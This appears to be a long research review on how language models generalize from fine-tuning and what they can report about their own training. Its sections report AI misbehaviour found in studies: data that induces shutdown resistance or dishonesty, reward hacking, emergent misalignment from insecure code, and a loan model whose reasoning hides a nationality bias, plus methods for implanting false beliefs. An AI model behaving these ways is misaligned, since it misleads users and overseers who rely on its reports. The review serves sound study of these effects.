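If a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, it may conclude that Raul speaks French. If it instead learns that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it may also conclude that Raul codes in Java. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of inference on five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They invented people, assigned them to five groups and gave each group a city and a language. The training data included everyone's city but only a fifth of the people's languages. The researchers then asked the models which languages the other people spoke.

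They measure the average rank of the right answer in the model's list of candidates, where 0 means first place. A model that ranked the five languages above all other candidates, but in random order, would average 2.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Sport and type of music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| OLMo | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.13 | 4.55 | 0.40 |
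| Mistral | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The models generalized the real languages to the new people almost perfectly, but invented associations less reliably. Including two further kinds of association that the table omits (countries with programming languages, and professions with colours), the models did better than an average rank of 2 in 17 of 20 cases. They needed as few as four people per group as examples with both facts.

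These results support Huang and colleagues' view that good and false inferences have the same cause. They call the false ones hallucination, which is a little harsh here. All the people from a given city whose programming language was stated in the training data used the same one, so a careful statistician might also have guessed Java. The models had not learned strongly enough from the rest of their training data that cities do not determine programming languages.

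The researchers analysed a transformer with a single layer to explain why an association spreads. Part of the layer multiplies the information that attention has gathered by a matrix, a table of weights, to produce scores for the possible answers. In real transformers this matrix is the product of two others, W = AB, but theorists often simplify the model by training W directly. The two versions can represent exactly the same functions, and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices got the unseen implications right.

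A table with one gap shows why. In it, 1 is the score that the training data require, and x is the model's score for the statement about Raul that is missing from the training data.

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Many values of x fit the training data, and the loss does not choose between them. But gradient descent, the procedure of many small adjustments, tends to end up at a solution that is small in a particular sense. When it trains W directly, it favours the smallest sum of squared entries, which here is

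3 + x²

The minimum is at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. When it trains two matrices, it favours the smallest "nuclear norm", a measure that is low when the rows of a table repeat one another. For this table, the square of the nuclear norm is

3 + x² + 2 × |1 − x|

and the minimum is at x = 1. Raul's row becomes a copy of Alice's. Put less formally, it takes less total weight to route both people through one shared feature than to keep a separate entry for each, and whatever the model has attached to that feature then applies to both. The arithmetic is the same if the second column is "codes in Java".

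Huang and colleagues prove a general result for their one-layer model. If the right answers in the training data lead their rivals by at least 1, then the right unseen answers lead by at least

min(√(m / n), 1)

where m is the number of people in each group with both facts and n the number with only the first. When a fifth of the people have both, the lead is at least 0.5. It stays above zero as long as m is at least 1, which fits the finding that a few examples are enough.

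This fills a gap in the compression argument, which gave no reason for a network with spare capacity to share anything. At least in this model, the training procedure itself is biased toward sharing. The proof assumes a single layer with a fixed attention pattern, and Huang and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work. The proof also concerns people who share a city and a language. Uriah Hawthorne shares his composition with nobody, so in his case there is no repeated row to copy.

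### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning can also spread a pattern much further than the examples require. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, reports that the model then acted as if it were from the nineteenth century in general. This is probably because one broad change, towards writing like a person of that time, makes all the old names more probable at once. But the examples didn't support a rule this general, since a narrower rule, to use old names only for birds, fits them perfectly.

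Terry looked for a similar effect with sports teams. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion weights, to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. He trained each on just under 100 examples. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, in line with the politics people associate with those regions.

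On nine political questions, both models' answers shifted from the original model's in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. Both became more favourable to the right to bear arms and to abortion. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, while the original almost always gave 9. When asked to explain their more extreme ratings, the models sometimes contradicted them or produced nonsense such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

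Since the two models changed alike, the cause is probably something their training had in common. Terry suggests that both learned to voice opinions, which the original model avoids, or that fine-tuning damaged them and the unusual ratings are partly noise. Neither explanation would mean that the models had found the link between regions and politics. Unexpected behaviour after narrow training is therefore evidence that a model has made a connection only if the behaviour changes in the direction that the connection would predict.

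Predicting such effects is difficult even for specialists. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated area. It produced 6,575 sets for eight target behaviours, including recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. In 63 per cent of trials in a test on 64 sets, machine-learning researchers correctly picked the behaviour a set would cause, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent. Because the search selected for surprise, these figures do not measure how common such effects are in ordinary training. But Ye and colleagues cite a case from ordinary training, Anthropic's finding that a set of business examples used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

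How far a trait spreads is more regular than this might suggest. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe answers in one area, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers in another, such as home repairs. If p is the rate in the first area and q the rate in the second, the results lay close to the line

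Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. A larger slope β means more of the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Changing the length of training or the size of the adjustments mostly moved a model along the line. To change the slope, the researchers had to restrict training to certain layers. For medicine and home repairs, β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

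So the same examples can lead a network to generalize more broadly or more narrowly, depending on which layers change. A change near the input can affect everything the later layers do, which may be why it spreads further. But excessive flattery, the other trait in the study, spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. And when they added steering vectors to one model instead of training it, the slope no longer fell with depth. It is still unclear how these lines relate to the steering vectors found in the city and function tasks.

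### Predicting well without the theory

A network could also learn a rule only from the sequences it is trained to predict. Researchers often test this with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They train a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. In 2023, Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues each used probes to read the board position from the activity of such networks. This suggested that a network trained only to predict the next move had learned to represent the board.

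Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a probe can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. They instead test how a trained network learns something new. They give every board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled games, and check its predictions for the rest. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A network that relies on board positions should give those sequences the same label, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different positions.

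A transformer trained on 20 million games did not behave this way, even though its preferred next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, no better than a transformer with no training on Othello. For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62, against 0.84 for the untrained one. With training, networks of other designs became better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart. The scores seem to measure something useful, because networks that scored well also learned other tasks that depend on the board faster, such as judging which player has more discs.

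When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board were the same as on the real one. The networks also tended to group together different positions that allowed the same moves. They had recovered as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move, which was all they were trained to do. This resembles Stich's example of the visual system, which can use information for one purpose without making it available for others.

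The same study includes a test from physics. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of their positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is 1 when predictions match exactly). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

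F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas then tried to summarise them for five samples of solar systems. It returned a different formula each time, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law.

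The strange formulas are best read as evidence that the transformer had not learned a law, since a search program returns a formula even when the predictions follow no rule. Part of the test may also have been unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, m₁, so the network could learn little about that mass from positions alone. This would make the overall size of the force hard to predict, but it would not explain why the predicted force failed to fall with the square of the distance along a single orbit.

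### Kepler's rule instead of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the first problem was how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which numbers were close together, and it learned this badly. The trained network represented the points of a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud. A network cannot find a law that depends on distance if it does not represent distances accurately.

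They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding random noise so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better, but one given the previous 100 positions still did not represent forces precisely. It represented the shape of the orbit instead, and probes could read the length and width of the ellipse from its activity with an R² of about 0.998. The network had in effect found Johannes Kepler's seventeenth-century rule that planets move in ellipses, and it predicted the next position by continuing the curve.

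Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. If the planet was at r(t − Δ) and is now at r(t), its next position is approximately

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + a × Δ²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it by the acceleration a, which comes from the force of gravity. To predict well from two positions, a network has to work out something equivalent to a. Probes could read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999 when it was limited to two positions, compared with about 0.9 when it had 100.

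This changes what the original failure means, because the network with the long view did find a general rule. It predicted better than the Newtonian network because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's rule was the right one to learn, judged by the training loss. It would fall short only in a task where ellipses don't help, such as computing a force.

The experiment is less encouraging as a model of discovery, because Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions and chose the restriction to match. They also knew which quantities to look for with their probes. They point out that the network represents the force but can't state an equation.

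### Choosing a rule and constructing one

The fine-tuned language models had already learned about many cities, functions and words, so identifying City 50337 only required picking the right city from among these. The orbit network started with random weights and was trained only on positions, so it had no concept of force to pick and no language in which to state a law. This explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. It also fits the language models' results on functions, which were good for adding a constant and got worse as the rules became more complicated.

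But having the concept is not enough. In the experiments with Gemma 3, training an add-on in every layer left the model almost unable to identify the city or function it had learned, while an add-on in a single well-chosen layer worked. The researchers think the larger add-on overfitted, meaning it learned the particular training examples too closely. The restriction to two positions similarly removed an alternative that predicted just as well. Both results fit the expectation that networks connect what they learn when storing it separately is difficult, but in both cases the experimenters imposed the restriction.

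In ordinary training, varied data could have the same effect as a deliberately chosen restriction. If a network had to predict falling stones and tides as well as orbits, learning ellipses would help little beyond the orbits, while a single law of gravity would help with all three. Neither orbit experiment trained the network on a second kind of motion, so neither tested whether variety would lead it to Newton's law without a restriction.

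## Does a network know anything about its training data as data?

The orbit networks learned rules about planets. A network might also learn about the training text itself, such as which sources are usually right, which passages are fiction, what it learned recently and which subjects are missing from the text.

Evidence that a network knows about its training data as data comes in three forms, which are easy to confuse. A probe may find the information inside the network, the information may affect what the model does, or the model may be able to state it. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a model that says "My knowledge ends in October 2023" may be repeating a sentence from its fine-tuning and still answer questions about 2024 correctly.

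### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from a source that has proved right before. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random strings, or aliases. Then they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages:

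1. The first stage contained questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Separate documents defined the aliases, each with a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". There were two tags, both meaningless. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did, so an alias defined as Socrates might belong to someone who lived in the UK.
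2. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions about them.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, counting an answer as right if it was true of the person named in the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well, and nothing in the second stage rewarded treating them differently, but it made more use of the reliable ones when it answered questions.

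Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, averaged over 20 runs with fresh aliases and tags. The difference was larger when they asked for the name behind an alias, although the model answered fewer of those questions correctly. It disappeared when each tag was right only half the time. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 5 per cent, the model relied on the tags too much. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers showed which were false.

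It is safer to conclude that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than that it learned to trust the reliable one. The researchers also gave some new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this third tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain this result, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on both stages together.

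The effect first became noticeable in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size. A weak version also appeared in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles and in a network that classifies images, so the effect doesn't depend on knowledge of sources learned in pretraining. But all the data were artificial, and no real source is as consistent as these tags.

### How a tag could change what the model learns

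One proposed explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in which changing the weights would increase its loss fastest, and training takes a small step the other way. If g₁ is the gradient for a definition and g₂ the gradient for a question about the same alias, a step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

−η × (g₁ · g₂)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and learning the definition also helps with the question. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly without getting better at the question.

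Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment in a model trained only on first-stage data, using definitions it had never seen. The definitions' gradients were more closely aligned with those of the matching questions when the definitions had the reliable tag. So the first stage had changed how much training on a new definition would affect the model's answers to the matching questions.

Earlier theoretical work suggests that the effect may arise because training with small batches tends to settle on weights for which the gradients of different examples agree. This agreement raises the loss less when a definition fits its answers than when it contradicts them. Consistent with this theory, the effect weakened with larger batches and almost disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything else, so the test is inconclusive.

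The other explanation is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learns, during the first stage, to draw on only one of those places when it answers questions. New definitions would be stored with earlier ones that had the same tag. If the model uses the tag when it answers, a probe should be able to read the tag from its activity at that moment. In the standard set-up the probe failed, although the model still favoured definitions with the reliable tag. In a July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov therefore calls this explanation wrong or incomplete as stated. A version of it could still be right if the model never retrieves anything from the place where it stores the unreliable definitions.

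The probe succeeded when the researchers put the alias before the tag, presumably because the model then had to predict the tag from the alias. This resembles the experiment with biographies, in which a model stored an employer under the wrong key. A model can respond to a source's track record during training and afterwards have no readable trace of which source taught it a given fact. The test questions were all about people, so the experiment leaves open whether the model could have identified the trustworthy tag.

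### Sources in ordinary text

Real documents give weaker clues. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models weigh sources, points out that pretraining text comes without metadata, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

Models learn something about named sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have built-in estimates of the credibility of eight news outlets, and that these estimates affect their answers. The estimates contain errors but correlate with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating service. When a model handles a source badly, its estimate of the source's credibility may be wrong, or the estimate may be right but go unused. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on news outlets.

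These studies concern sources in a model's prompt. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined sources in training data. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat some claim as true, and another model trains on them. One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Rewriting the documents to make the people and institutions in them look more or less credible had no strong effect on how firmly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

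This does not necessarily conflict with the experiment on tags. In that experiment, the tag helped the model predict whether a definition would fit other training text. The cake documents all agreed, so the model gained nothing by discounting some of them. There were also so many of them (40,000 in the main experiments) that a small difference in how much the model learned from each would hardly show in the total. A better test would train a model on equal numbers of documents from two sources that contradict each other.

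### Text marked as false

Suppose a training document opens with "The document below is false" and then states that cakes should bake at 450°F. The loss still rewards the model for predicting every word of the claim. The model could learn to expect the claim only after such a warning, but this document doesn't train it to keep the claim out of its other answers.

Informal experiments suggest that flatly stating that a training document is false has almost no effect on whether a model believes its claims. gabeorosan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, followed up a paper on "negation neglect" by fine-tuning models on false documents with different framings. Models believed the claims significantly less when the document was attributed to a known fiction author or came with a rebuttal of similar length by a credible expert. gabeorosan thinks this is because these framings resemble the model's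 original training data, in which novels and rebuttals are common but bare denials of whole documents are rare.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. In one run, they replaced their meaningless tags with "is" and "is not" and trained only on definitions. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on the person's country or other attributes. Apparently, even "is not" statements taught the model to associate the alias with the name.

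Models also have trouble with negation in a prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, recent models gave the same answer as they would without the "not", such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" Negation works inside the network by suppressing that answer, and the model still gives it if the suppression is too weak. Training on a denial could fail for a similar reason, since the denial mentions what it rules out, but an experiment on prompts can't establish how training changes the weights.

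A model may correctly represent whether a negated statement is true and still answer wrongly. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes with models' own judgements on negated statements about geography. It measured both by d′, the number of standard deviations between the scores for true and false statements, where 0 means no discrimination. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the answers of the OLMo 2 base model, which had only been pretrained, reached a d′ of just 0.80. Another base model, Apertus, scored −0.88, which means it tended to rate the false statements as truer. Fine-tuning on example answers corrected both models' judgements by teaching them to use information they already represented.

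### How firmly a false belief holds

Slocum and colleagues tested how far a model trained on documents that assert a false claim treats that claim as true. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The facts ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. All but the most absurd carried over to related tasks. A model taught a false baking temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven, and the belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

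Warnings after the fact had little effect either. When the researchers told the model that its recent fine-tuning had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, its belief fell only slightly. In a separate test, they asked Qwen3, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was. Letting it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. Writing out steps had helped models combine two facts that they could not combine in one pass, but here the steps drew on the same altered weights as the answer. The model sometimes noted that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F.

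Yet the network often held some sign that the claim was false. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, though not the most plausible ones. They may have partly relied on a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

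*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing a believer. Slocum and colleagues partly answer this by comparing a model trained on documents with one simply instructed to pretend that a claim was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but gave up the claim much more readily when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while the model trained on documents mostly kept it. This rules out a shallow pretence in the trained model, but the tests can't distinguish a belief from a role that the model keeps up under all these challenges.

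A model can keep a belief under questioning even if the belief has little influence on its later learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Training that rewards this can make a model misbehave in other areas too. The researchers tried to prevent that by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. The documents in effect gave the model a way to interpret its later training, but that training still had its harmful effect.

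### When the model learned something

A network could also store information about when it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on six sets of facts in sequence. Each set covered different people, and the 16,000 people in total again had aliases. The researchers then asked the network about each alias, recorded its activity and averaged the activity over each set. Plotted in two suitably chosen dimensions, the six averages lay close to a straight line, in the order of training.

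A probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, including people it had not been trained on. It was less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring sets. The same direction appeared in separate runs with different data, which suggests the model already had it before fine-tuning.

The direction seems to track the strength of a memory more than its age. Training again on an early set moved that set to the recent end, so the signal reflects the last encounter more than the first. But training on a set for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it toward the recent end, and sets the model had never seen lay at the opposite end. The researchers tested simple versions of this idea by matching early and recent examples on measures of the network's activity and confidence, but the probes could still tell them apart at most points in the text. After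 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the signal remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that the model can learn to report this information, though they do not claim that it uses the information in ordinary operation. After further fine-tuning on examples, a model trained on two sets could identify which set an alias came from with 79.8 per cent accuracy on aliases that were not among the examples. The model could therefore access the information internally, but it needed extra training to report it.

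The network retained information about how recently it had encountered a person, but hardly any about when it had encountered a particular document. In another version of the experiment, every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each. Probes could identify the stage of a particular question only about 60 per cent of the time, and this ability disappeared after mixed training.

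A model that could tell which facts it learned recently might use this to spot facts that someone had just implanted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on false facts like those about cakes leaves traces that researchers can read by comparing a network's activity before and after the fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues asked models what false information they had recently been trained on, and some models named the right subject. But they named it about as often when asked for something true, so the subject was prominent in the model but not marked as false. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made models name the right subject less often. Adding a special marker to the start of every synthetic document almost eliminated these correct answers, while the models' belief in the false facts stayed about as strong.

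### Knowing what it does not know

The difference between people the model had seen and people it had not suggests that a network registers whether a subject is familiar. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues that found a signal distinguishing known from unknown names. But familiarity does not imply knowledge. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of Quahog, Rhode Island, a fictional city that a model has probably encountered in its training text but that has no real location to know.

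Researchers usually judge a model's awareness of its own knowledge by calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

so that it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Calibration alone is not enough. A model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and states a confidence of 60 per cent for every one of them, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which answers it knows. A second measure is therefore the gap

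P(correct | says it knows) − P(correct | says it does not know)

which is zero for a model whose claims carry no information.

A model asked to judge an answer it has just written can assess it as text in its context, so its judgment is weak evidence of what it knew in advance. *AwarenessBench* (2026) therefore asks a question in one conversation and, in another, asks whether the model could answer it correctly.

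*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) applied this kind of comparison to 2,226 facts and four models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. It tested each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score about 27 per cent, and separately asked the model whether it knew each fact. The models' answers about what they knew did not reliably match their test results. Part of the mismatch may come from the multiple-choice format, because a model can recognise an answer among several options that it could not have produced unaided. In that case, it would be partly right to deny knowing the fact. The newest of the four models came out in 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

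### Knowing where its knowledge ends

A model's cutoff date is the point at which its training text stops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoff date each model's developers gave, the date the model gave when asked, and a date measured from where the model's performance changes abruptly. The table shows five of the models and the latest measured date for each.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured date |
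|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None given | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | April 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |

Models tend to place their training cutoff too early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was about 18 months too early, and only Command A, of the five models, gave a date later than the measured one. A single cutoff is also a simplification, since the measurements often showed performance dropping at two different dates.

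A likely reason for the early answers is that people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose, for illustration, that after t months a share

1 − e^(−t/12)

of all the text that will ever mention an event has appeared. At its cutoff, a model would then have 63 per cent of the eventual text about events a year old, but only 8 per cent of the text about events a month old. If it judged its cutoff by where its knowledge becomes thin, it would name a date well before the true one. Training text also contains statements by older models about their own, earlier cutoffs, which a newer model may copy.

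A correct date can be equally misleading. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023, as OpenAI's documentation did, and denied knowing of any event from November 2023 onwards. Its knowledge could extend a few months further. The stated date affected which events the model would discuss, but it did not accurately describe what the weights contained. The match with the documentation suggests that the model had learned the date like any other fact or had found it in its instructions.

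Even developers do not always give a precise cutoff date for a model's training data. *Re-Search* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's documentation for its V4-Flash model dates some of the data to as late as about May 2025, while an outside audit of the model's answers puts its effective cutoff in July. To work out such a date from its weights, a model would have to compare how much it knows about one month with how much it knows about the next. It could try this in written steps, by listing events month by month and noting where its recall ends, provided that it can distinguish real memories from plausible inventions.

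## Can a network report what training has taught it?

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that language models can describe a behaviour they learned purely from examples, with no document that describes it. They fine-tuned models on choices, code or conversations that all showed one tendency, then asked about the tendency with none of the examples in the context. A model that states its own cutoff date may be repeating a sentence from its training, but that would not explain how a model can describe a tendency it learned only from examples.

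### Naming a trait from examples of it

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. For the last column, the researchers trained only a steering vector, as in the experiments with renamed cities.

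| Training examples | One of the questions | Fine-tuning in every layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| Writing code with security flaws | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 87% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" without saying it first | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
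| The same game with "spring" | Define the word you want the user to say. | 68% | 61% |

Some of these questions are harder than others. When a model trained to prefer gambles answers "risk", it is making another choice of the kind it practised, so the perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems. The code question is harder because the model practised writing code but must now judge it. In the word game, a player loses by saying the word, so the model has to name something that its training rewarded it for leaving out.

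When Bozoukov and colleagues used the vector from the risk training and asked about code, or used the vector from the code training and asked about risk, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers fitted the behaviour they asked about. This is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning of this sort makes a model describe itself as reckless or careless.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to 800 trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in general. They then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful each model's responses were and asked the model to rate its own harmfulness. Models that gave more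 harmful responses tended to rate themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models.

The models' self-ratings followed the direction of change in their harmfulness better than its size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' measured harmfulness rose to 0.71 and fell only to 0.43 after the repair, while their self-ratings rose to 0.62 and fell to 0.14. The self-ratings could also have risen without self-knowledge, since a model that has learned to give wrong answers might rate itself as harmful simply because "harmless" used to be the right answer. This doesn't explain why the code models also rated themselves as more harmful, but a model that has started to talk like a villain may describe itself as one as part of that role.

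### Preferences drawn at random

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used preferences that no model could guess and that have no ready-made name. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as noise and price. The value of an option to a character was

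U = Σ p(i) × (x(i) − min(i)) / (max(i) − min(i))

where p(i) is the character's weight for attribute i, x(i) is the option's value for that attribute, and min(i) and max(i) are the ends of its range. The training examples showed only pairs of options and the character's choice. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model to state the five weights, without reasoning in writing. Common sense is no help here, because Samsa is as likely to want a noisy machine as a quiet one.

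The largest model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, learned to make good choices before it could accurately report what they depended on. In a copy saved early in training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. In a later copy, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to state weights. Smaller versions learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately. Two of them tended to state the opposite of their actual preferences, and the researchers can't explain why.

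The accuracy of the reports seems to depend on where in the network the preferences are stored. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of the training layer by layer, they found that the later copy relied on layers about five or six earlier than the first copy did. They also took a 14-billion-weight model that could not report its preferences and retrained it, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. It then reported them much better. The order of the layers seems to matter, as it does with two-hop questions, because the preferences have to come early enough for the layers that put them into words to use them.

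The question asks how heavily "you" weighted each attribute, but these reports are about Samsa and other invented characters. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can state the rule behind many examples as much as it tests self-knowledge. In a single run, the 32-billion-weight model could reason in writing before reporting, and its reports were comparatively accurate even early in training. It may have made some sample choices in writing and inferred the preferences from them.

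### Explanations that leave out the cause

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, examined the reasoning a model writes while making a decision. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-weight model to approve every Canadian loan applicant and reject every American. The model had to write out its analysis first, but the reward depended only on the format and the final recommendation. After training, about 99.5 per cent of its recommendations on 2,000 new applications followed this rule, but its analysis never gave nationality as a factor.

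Instead, the model gave other reasons. For example, it assessed a Canadian and an American, both 65-year-old men with identical finances, who each spent about $1,090 a year more than they earned. It called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of possible financial strain for the American.

When the researchers kept the model's analysis but switched the nationality in the application, about 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, so nationality affected the recommendations mainly by slanting the analysis. The researchers point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally. If the model never writes that Canadians should get loans, rewards cannot make it write that more often. Its earlier training as a chat assistant may also have discouraged it from judging people by nationality.

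The study tests something different from the work of Betley and colleagues, with which it is often contrasted. Nobody asked the loan model afterwards whether it favoured Canadians, so it might have been able to report that it did. The study does show that an explanation written alongside a decision can omit the cause of the decision. This also happens with biases that nobody set out to teach. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search of six models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. The search found previously unknown biases that the models' reasoning did not mention.

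*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* fine-tuned two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to do several tasks, each in one forward pass, and then questioned them. One task was an invented board game, Hot Square Capture, in which a piece can capture only when it moves from certain squares. Both models got better at choosing moves, but not at explaining them or stating the rules. They made up rules, for instance that the square between the two pieces had to be a special one. The results for chess were similar.

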